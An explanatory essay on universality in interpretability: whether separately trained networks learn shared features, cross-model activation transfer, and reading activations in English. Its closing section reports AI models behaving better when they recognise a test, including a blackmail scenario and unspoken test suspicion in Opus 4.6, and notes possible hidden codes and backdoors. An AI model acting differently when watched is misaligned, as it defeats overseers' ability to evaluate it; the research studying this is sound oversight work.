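# Why universality matters for AI alignment: transferable interpretability and shared concepts

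## The claim that networks learn the same things, and two arguments built on it

Universality is the claim that different neural networks, trained separately, learn the same internal features and mechanisms. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines a network's internals as well as its outputs to work out what it computes. Researchers in AI alignment, who want AI systems to do what people intend, care about the claim for two reasons. If it is true, what they learn about one model should carry over to others, including larger future models. And if networks converge on something close to human concepts, people have a better chance of recognising what a model represents and of supervising it.

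The word "universality" has an older use in statistical physics, where systems that differ greatly at the microscopic level, such as magnets and fluids, follow the same mathematical laws near a critical point. Physicists explain this by showing that most small-scale details don't affect large-scale behaviour, so many systems fall into a few classes. The claim about neural networks had no such theory behind it when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) published its best-known statement in *Zoom In*. They argued for it by comparing networks to cells and to the anatomy of animals.

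### Activations, features and circuits

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each containing many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs are good. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for a given input, one number per neuron. A representation is the way the network encodes something, such as the presence of a dog, in its activations.

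A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks. Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. If a(x) is the vector of the layer's activations for an input x, and the vector d is the direction, the strength of the feature is the dot product d · a(x), a number that is high when the property is present. In the simplest case, the direction corresponds to one neuron.

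A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a computation. If W is the matrix of weights between two neighbouring layers, the connection from a feature with direction d₁ in the earlier layer to a feature with direction d₂ in the later one is d₁Wd₂ᵀ. The earlier feature excites the later one if this number is positive and inhibits it if the number is negative. One circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built, detects cars by responding to windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

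Researchers must identify the features of two networks before they can test universality by comparing them feature by feature, and they still disagree about how to find the right list of features. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cases like this persuaded much of the field that networks store unrelated features in the same neurons, which is called superposition. Many researchers therefore turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once.

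In 2026 some of them returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, went further and argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original evidence for superposition had been misread. But Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

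### The evidence from image networks

Olah and colleagues proposed universality as the last of three claims, all of which they called speculative. The first two were that networks consist of understandable features and that weights connect these features into understandable circuits. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. One of Schwann's claims, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong, but Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

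Researchers already accepted that the first layer of almost any network trained on photographs learns the same simple edge-like filters. The new evidence concerned two slightly more complex features:

- Curve detectors respond to a curved line or boundary in one particular orientation. They come in families whose members between them cover the full circle.
- High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth, blurry texture on the other. They seem to help a network find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus.

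The authors showed both in four image classifiers with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported seeing a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet.

Within InceptionV1, the evidence for curve detectors was thorough. When researchers generated images to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family started. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

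The evidence from comparing networks was much weaker, and the authors called it "anecdotal". Earlier work had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but they did not think correlation could show that two neurons detect the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's whole body would fire on many of the same pictures. A proper test would characterise several features in detail, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. They had not yet done this, and they left open whether most features recur across networks or only a few low-level visual ones do.

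Olah sounded more confident a year later. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that the same circuits form even when the training data and the architecture differ, and that he found this more remarkable than the recurrence of the features. He also pointed to overlaps with human vision. Such overlaps would be strong evidence, since a brain differs from an image classifier in both architecture and training. *Zoom In* described a still stronger test, in which biologists would find a previously unknown feature that artificial networks had predicted. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

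### The transfer argument

Whether features recur across networks affects how researchers should study them. Olah and colleagues drew a comparison with biology. If every species had cells with completely different parts, they wrote, it would make little sense to study cells in general, and biologists would study a few important species instead. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter most to society, and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for a mixture, in which some lessons carry over and others have to be learned from scratch.

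In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term aims, Olah (2023) stated the hopeful view that each universal feature researchers discover gives them "a stable foothold in the future models we study". This transfer argument needs four premises.

1. Separately trained models form analogous features and circuits.
2. They go on doing so as models grow larger and training methods change.
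3. Researchers can find a known feature in a new model with less effort than it took to discover it.
4. What they established about the feature in the old model, such as what activates it and what it causes, is also true of its counterpart in the new one.

It follows that work on today's models reduces the work that tomorrow's will need.

Olah's evidence bears mostly on the first premise, and he claimed only that universality is likely to hold to some extent. Most of the value for safety lies in extrapolating to larger models, and two features shared by a few image classifiers provide little evidence about those. Features could also recur while their roles change. Two language models might both have a feature that tracks whether a user is upset, but it might lead to gentler replies in one and a harder sales pitch in the other. A researcher who carried over the label from one to the other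 would identify the feature correctly but misjudge how it affects the model's behavior.

The argument still applies when transfer is only partial. If a third of what researchers know about one model holds for its successor, they save some work. How much they save depends on their goals, and the field's goals have changed since 2023. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Teams with these priorities have less use for a complete table of features, but they still have reason to want transfer, because a tool for monitoring one model's activations is more useful if it does not have to be rebuilt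 for the next.

### The oversight argument

The hope that people could supervise a model by recognising its concepts asks for more than agreement between networks. It too has four premises.

1. Models converge with each other.
2. The point they converge on is close to human concepts.
3. People can therefore recognise those concepts inside a model.
4. The concepts they recognise are the ones that drive the model's decisions.

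Models could converge with each other and still end up far from human concepts. High-low frequency detectors are a mild example. They appeared in all four of the networks that Olah and colleagues displayed, yet they at first confused the researchers, who had not anticipated them. The explanation proved simple once someone had found it, and people gained a new visual concept. But convergence does not guarantee a simple explanation. Suppose every strong network trained on chemical data learned to track the same property of molecules, and defining that property took forty measurements and a page of conditions. No chemist would recognise the property, even though all the networks had learned it.

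The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that increasingly capable models converge on one shared representation of reality, therefore supports the first premise but is not enough to establish the second. The natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would give more support to the second, since it holds that the world favours certain concepts, so that many kinds of mind will learn them. The transfer argument does not depend on that claim, because a chemist who had worked out the strange property once could look for it in the next network and save as much labour as if the concept had been familiar.

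Even concepts that people share with a model may be hard to find in it. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a review of Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Filan observed that human concepts are by definition easy for humans to understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of the brain. So even if a model's concepts are similar to human ones, recognising them depends on tools, and better tools might make it possible.

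The last premise is the easiest to overlook. Olah gives an example from image networks, which reliably contain a detector for dog heads. The layers just before it have separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A researcher who trains a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's activations) on one of those earlier layers will find that it predicts dog heads very accurately, although the network may have no dog-head feature there yet. In that case, the researcher has recognised a familiar concept while the network is computing with different ones. A probe for deception could be accurate and still mislead in the same way. To rule this out, researchers have to change the feature or the weights, predict what the model will do differently, and check whether it does.

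### How legibility might change as models improve

Whether models stay close to human concepts may depend on how capable they are. In the 2019 post, Hubinger described a graph Olah used to draw, which plots how interpretable models are against how powerful they are. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because anyone can read their coefficients. Middling models are harder. Olah's explanation was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. As models get stronger, their concepts become clearer, and Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this to continue up to about human level. Beyond that, he expected concepts to stay crisp, in that the model uses them consistently, but to become increasingly alien, in that people do not have them.

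Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation, but Olah replied underneath that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time. Another commenter asked where the graph would place AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Olah said, in what he called wild speculation, that it must have abstractions that human players lack, though he hoped people could still understand them with effort. He described the downward slope as a region of abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them, but that take more and more effort to understand. The worry is that this effort grows as systems become more powerful and oversight matters more.

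The graph was a conjecture, and Filan thought the evidence for its rising part was weak. Image classifiers appeared to use concepts close to human ones, but it was hard to reason about those concepts with confidence without knowing how a network constructs them. Cammarata's later results give reason to redraw the middle of the graph. He retrained InceptionV1 with newer improvements in architecture, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of size, and all were broadly interpretable. The smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several.

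If he is right, the confusion in the middle came from design flaws, not a shortage of capacity. That is good news for interpreting present models, but it removes Olah's reason for expecting clarity to improve with scale. It also leaves the alien end of the graph untested, because a classifier that learns to reproduce human labels rarely needs to go beyond human categories. Even if a model's parts are clear, there can be a lot of them to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models must keep active per token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell with size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold, so someone interpreting the larger model neuron by neuron would have much more to read.

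Hubinger was less troubled than Olah by the final decline because he thought it resulted from assuming that the human overseer works unaided. With an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person working with the help of AI systems, he found it plausible that interpretability would keep rising or at least level off at a high level. An AI assistant that already had the unfamiliar concept could point out where it was active and describe its consequences in terms a person can follow.

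He offered no experiment to support the proposal, which also moves part of the problem to the assistant. Olah wrote in 2023 that if people rely on AI to audit AI, they must ask whether to trust the auditor. He did not think this objection was insurmountable, but he expected many ways around it to make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. Universality makes the problem harder, because an assistant that shares a model's concepts is well placed to interpret them but may also share the model's faults. Olah saw a possible middle course in which AI speeds up the research and people still verify the important parts. This requires those parts to remain simple enough for people to check.

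## Moving facts and findings from one language model to another

Two models can have similar representations without either being able to use the other's. In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether language models can use each other's representations. They copied one model's activation for a subject such as France, converted it with a simple formula and put it into a second model. The second model then often answered as though its prompt had been about that subject.

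### Extract, map and swap

The model that supplies the activation is the donor, and the model that receives it is the recipient. Without the donor's activation, a recipient given "The capital of Germany is" outputs "Berlin". The experiment has three steps.

1. Extract: copy the donor's activation at the word "France" in one chosen layer.
2. Map: convert that activation to fit the recipient.
3. Swap: write the result over the recipient's activation at "Germany" and let its later layers run. When the swap works, the recipient answers "Paris".

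Language models recall facts in a way that resembles a lookup. The early and middle layers build an activation at the last token of the subject, and later layers use it as a key to retrieve the answer from the weights. The researchers move only this key, so the recipient model has to retrieve the answer from its own weights.

The map is

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

where z_A is the donor's activation, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average activations over a set of training facts, R is a rotation and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. To find R, the researchers subtract the averages and arrange the activations as the columns of two matrices, Z_A and Z_B, with the facts in the same order. They then factor the product Z_B Z_Aᵀ into UΣVᵀ, which is a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. Dropping the stretch leaves R = UVᵀ, the rotation that brings the two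 sets of points closest together. The scale is s = ‖Z_B‖ / ‖Z_A‖, where ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. (R may include a reflection, and it can connect models whose activations differ in length.)

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the models had these for four countries:

| Country | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | (4, 1) | (5, 9) |
| Spain | (0, 1) | (5, 1) |
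| Japan | (2, 2) | (3, 5) |
| Egypt | (2, 0) | (7, 5) |

The averages are (2, 1) in the donor and (5, 5) in the recipient. After subtracting them, Italy is (2, 0) in the donor and (0, 4) in the recipient, while Japan is (0, 1) and (−2, 0). The product Z_B Z_Aᵀ has rows (0, −4) and (16, 0), and its stretches are 16 and 4. Setting both stretches to 1 gives R, which has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) and is a quarter turn anticlockwise. The squared entries add up to 40 in the recipient and 10 in the donor, so s = √(40/10) = 2.

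Suppose the donor's activation for France, which was not used in the fit, is (3, 2). Subtracting the donor's average gives (1, 1), the quarter turn gives (−1, 1), doubling gives (−2, 2), and adding the recipient's average gives (3, 7). The researchers would then replace the recipient's activation for Germany with (3, 7).

A rotation preserves every distance and angle between the donor's activations, so the method should work only if the two models already arrange their subjects in nearly the same shape.

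### How often the swap works

Cheng and colleagues used 12 base models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. Base models have not had the further training that makes a chat assistant. The researchers tested 20 donor–recipient pairs on 8,800 facts covering 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, they kept only the facts that both models could recall. They fitted the rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers on a second set and measured the results on a third. No subject appeared in more than one set, so they measured the results only on subjects the rotation had not been fitted on.

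In the median pair, 41% of swaps made the recipient generate the donor's answer, and the range across pairs was 34% to 46%. With random or shuffled rotations, at most 2.2% of swaps did. Swapping in the recipient's own activation for France, which gives a natural ceiling, worked in only 55% of cases, perhaps because other activations still carry information about Germany. An activation from another model is therefore about three-quarters as effective as the recipient's own.

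More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, which can fit any linear map but penalises large weights, beat the rotation in one pair and lost to it in 11. A small trained network also beat it in one pair and lost in 11. If the models' representations matched only in some complicated way, these maps should have had an advantage.

Rotating from model A to model B and then to model C kept a median 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C, which suggests that the models share one structure rather than a separate accidental match for each pair. Much of that structure lies in relatively few dimensions, since a rotation that used only 256 principal components of each model (the directions in which its activations vary most) kept 74% of the full accuracy.

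Cheng and colleagues use the term "dark memories" for facts that a recipient stores but fails to recall. A rotated donor activation recovered 18% of them. The researchers suggest that recall can fail because the key is ineffective, even though the knowledge is in the weights. This explanation holds only if the donor's activation does not itself contain the answer. A donor reading "The capital of France is" has already processed "capital" when it reaches "France", so the key could contain some trace of "Paris".

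### From a state to a finding

Two days later, Trask (2026) went much further, arguing in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that if models are all converging on the same representations, worries about AI improving itself without limit may be mistaken. The experiment is too narrow to support this, because it covers only facts about named subjects and its largest model is far smaller than frontier models. It is still good evidence for the first premise of the transfer argument, that separately trained models form analogous features, at least for this kind of content.

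Other work suggests that the result also holds outside the Stanford setup. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted a rotation between models trained on different languages, using activations at the ends of translated sentences. The same rotation moved facts between the models at a different position in the text, without refitting. The paper calls this a proof of existence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted a rotation on one set of concepts and used it to steer models towards concepts outside that set.

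However, researchers can rotate an activation without understanding it, whereas the transfer argument is about findings, such as that a direction tracks whether an answer is correct or that a circuit performs a certain step. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which models implement similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. Detailed findings should transfer more easily under strong universality. The swap supports a version of the strong claim for one stage of factual recall, but it does not test the algorithms in the later layers.

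Probes are the simplest findings to move. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved them between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat-trained models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They found each probe using labelled examples in one model, then transferred it to another through a linear map fitted on unlabelled prompts. The probes included a sentiment probe, which separates positive from negative reviews, and a direction that picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

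Success depended on the prompts used to fit the map. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the correctness direction achieved only 16% of the improvement that the target model's own direction gives on a set of science questions. Adding unlabelled prompts of the kind the direction is applied to raised this to 88%. A similar addition raised the sentiment probe's accuracy from 81.7% to 89.6%, level with the target's own probe. With a map fitted only on mathematics problems, the sentiment probe reached just 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Small differences in format mattered too. The ordinary questions included 600 from the same science collection, but without candidate answers attached, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by an answer.

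This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a probe, because unlabelled prompts are easy to collect. It is less encouraging for a deception monitor, because developers may not have prompts that reliably put a new model into the state the monitor is meant to detect, and a map fitted on ordinary conversation could fail in that state. Armstrong and colleagues also used these two probes only to read activations, so their results do not show that the target model acts on what the probes detect.

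Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give reason to doubt that models use the information a transferred probe reads. They also found that a probe for correctness transfers between models, though weakly. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the information the probe used, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed.

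Usama and Chang also compared layers before and after the point where a probe can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process input should transfer, while findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't. The Stanford swap is consistent with this, since it moves a key from the earlier part of the network and the recipient model does the remaining computation.

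Circuits may also be hard to match because one model can have several that do the same job. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that take two steps. One, for example, requires identifying Simba as the hero of *The Lion King* before naming the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first step alone usually changed the model's preferred answer to "Simba".

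Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In three small models, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer on 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 questions, respectively. This happened mostly when the model was less sure of its answer. A researcher who has described one such group and looks for its counterpart in another model may therefore be looking for one of several groups that can each change the answer.

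### One dictionary for several models

Researchers normally train a new sparse autoencoder for every model and label its features again. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tried to make findings portable from the start by using a single list of features for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activations into strengths for the shared features, and its own decoder, which converts those strengths back into activations. During training, all four models process the same text. The system adds together their normalised feature strengths and activates the features with the highest totals for every model. In half of the training steps, it selects features using only one randomly chosen model's strengths, so that the shared features can later be used with any model on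 its own. Training also rewards the system for reconstructing one model's activations from another's features.

The shared list retained 96.6% of the explained variance that separate autoencoders achieved, where explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that an autoencoder reproduces. Feature strengths in different models were 1.8 times as strongly correlated as when the researchers trained autoencoders separately and paired up their features afterwards. Labels also carried over between models. Those that passed a strict clarity test in at least one model averaged 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across all four, but they covered only about 17% of the combinations of feature and model.

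The most relevant test for the transfer argument is adding a new model. The researchers froze the list and its labels and trained only an encoder and decoder for the new model. When they left out each of the four models in turn and added it later, this method explained about 98% as much variance as an autoencoder dedicated to that model. For a chat-trained version of the Llama model, it did as well as a dedicated autoencoder.

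The method pushes the models to share features, so its success is weak evidence that they would have formed the same ones on their own. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared list is achievable for the models they tested. They also found that a feature's meaning transfers better than its effect on a model's output. Scores for that effect had an average correlation of just 0.48 between models. A label could therefore be right in both models while the consequences differ, as in the case of the upset user. They also built the list from English web text, at a single depth in small models.

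### Features that change between training runs

A periodic table of features should have the same entries no matter who draws it up. Sparse autoencoders have trouble meeting this standard even within one model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when Paulo and Belrose trained them on the same model and data in 2025, changing only the random starting point, about 70% of the features differed.

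Good reconstruction does not ensure that two sparse autoencoders learn the same features, because many different lists of features can evidently describe the same activations about equally well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On the model Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

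Some of the instability may be an artefact. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined five models whose activations vary mainly along one dominant direction. The 50 most important features agreed only 5–11% of the time between training runs, because each run divided up the dominant direction differently. Removing that direction raised agreement to between 73% and 99.5%. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports more consistent features from a different training method, which finds the best combination of features for each activation before updating the list of features. Consistency is necessary for a periodic table of features but not sufficient, since a method could return the same arbitrary list every time.

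Another possibility is that the stable unit is larger than a single feature. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different models that were active on the same words. They found that the paired features were arranged similarly in each model, apart from a rotation. They removed features with no good partner, so the result describes only the features that matched. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the effect of a rotation with nine separately trained copies of a very small model. The copies' features appeared to match, but an autoencoder from one copy failed badly on another's activations, which the post attributes to an unknown rotation between the two copies.

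If this is right, researchers could map regions of related features and their relative positions in one model, then use a rotation to find those regions in the next. The map would still save work, but it would be harder to use it to support a claim like "this model has no feature for deceiving its overseer", because a missing entry might only mean that this training run divided the region differently.

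### Measuring convergence

The swap covers only existing models, but the second premise of the transfer argument is about what happens as models improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that networks converge as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. As evidence, they showed that better language models were more similar to vision models in which images and captions they placed close together. Much of the research since then has been a dispute over how to measure this similarity, and three measures matter most.

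- Neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to each input in both models and averages the share that the two sets have in common.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' complete tables of similarities between inputs, and equals 1 if they match up to scale. It is the score that Usama and Chang used.
- Spanning-tree overlap links all the inputs using the shortest possible total length in each model and counts the links that both have.

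*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures by chance. For n inputs and activations of length d, the chance level of CKA grows roughly with d/n, so wider models look more alike. The chance level of neighbour overlap is only k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With two 32-layer models, they are reporting the highest of 1,024 scores.

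To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that captions no longer matched their images, and recomputed the best score each time. If c is a high score among the shuffled results, a real score s becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c. After this calibration, the upward trend in CKA largely disappeared. Neighbour overlap still grew with scale, but the distances to those neighbours did not converge. The researchers proposed that models converge only on which items are near each other.

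*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that CKA differs from neighbour overlap both in looking at the whole arrangement and in depending on exact distances. The paper used spanning trees to look at the whole arrangement without depending on exact distances, and found that agreement still rose with scale after calibration.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) went further in their October reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that about 88% of the shared tree links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so spanning trees add little new evidence. They also showed that the calibration can remove a global trend. The chance level of the best match over many layers rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so the correction can sharply lower larger models' scores. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed a trend of 0.68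 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the CKA trend among language models kept its original direction after calibration. They consider global convergence an open question.

In November, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the original trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that models of the same kind agree much more than vision and language models do. Most of the dispute is about the harder comparison between vision and language models, so it doesn't undermine a successful rotation between two language models. It does leave the premise about larger models with less support than the 2024 results seemed to give it.

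A May 2026 finding raises a more basic doubt about similarity scores. Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for untrained versions with random weights. Chance inflation of CKA is unlikely to fully explain the higher untrained score, because neighbour overlap, which has a chance level below 1%, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the models' common architecture and argue that training makes the models less similar.

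A high score can therefore reflect how similar networks process the same text, even if they share no concepts. This explanation is hard to extend to the Stanford swap. An untrained network has not learned that France is more like Italy than like a novel, so a rotation fitted on other subjects would have little basis for mapping France correctly.

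## Reading a large model's internal states in English

Researchers can rotate an activation from one model into another without knowing what it means, but a human overseer has to know. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for turning an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Their paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explains how the method works and how they used it to audit Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

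### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that work on the activations of a third, the target. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. A description that leaves out a lot will produce a poor reconstruction, so researchers can score descriptions by reconstruction quality without knowing the correct description in advance.

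One training step goes as follows.

1. The researchers run text through the target and copy its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A placeholder token marks where the vector belongs, and a rescaled copy of h replaces the numbers that would normally represent that token. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
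3. The reconstructor reads the description and outputs its estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its estimate closer to h. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output consists of separate words, which cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts. In the version for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

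Both models begin as copies of the target. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so without further training it responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text, and first trained both models on pairs of activations and summaries.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

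where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many activations. Always guessing h̄ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the score would be 0.7. Training on the summaries typically brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

### Whether the content fits human words

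A low reconstruction error does not require readable text. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the score rose. Two language models can evidently pass an activation through text that no person understands, so a high score alone does not support the oversight argument.

To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the score only slightly, though they would probably have broken a code that depended on exact wording or order. Removing contradictory claims or compressing each description to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially, but these changes also removed information. The first three tests are good evidence that ordinary language can express much of what a large model represents,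 as the second premise of the oversight argument requires.

The summaries weaken this evidence somewhat. The prompt asked Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet, and the researchers acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The verbalizer therefore first learned to describe activations from the guesses of another model, itself trained on human writing. If the target model had a concept with no English name, the verbalizer might describe the nearest familiar one, and the reconstructor might learn to map that description back to the correct activation. The description would then mislead a human reader, and paraphrasing it would not reveal the problem.

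The text does not recover 20–40% of the variance. Some of this is probably a failure of the method, because the score was still rising slowly with further training, and some may be content that can't be put into words. We can't tell the two apart from the reconstruction error. Nor does the error measure importance, since a minor variation in an activation could strongly affect what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry about models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other techniques can detect it.

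### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

The descriptions have helped researchers explain a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They therefore suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they later found such data.

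Their main application was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, which makes the test misleading. Nanda and colleagues describe this happening with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests dropped to 0%, but rose to roughly 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations.

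A model that suspects a test does not always write that down. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it tries to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's description of one activation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

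Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this more widely by sampling 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's everyday coding work met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives the rate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, as 26%, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

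Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations where they tried it, and subtracting the direction lowered the rate on all six. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. The descriptions therefore track something related to being tested, but a rate of 26% does not mean the model is 26% confident, because the rate depends on how many tokens are sampled.

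The method also misses cases. Across the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. This is partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a response of several thousand, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. An overseer who finds no sign of evaluation awareness in the descriptions therefore has only weak evidence that the model does not suspect a test.

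The last premise of the oversight argument is that the concepts people recognise actually drive the model's decisions. The researchers tested this by editing descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ. Then they changed the model's activation to

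h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

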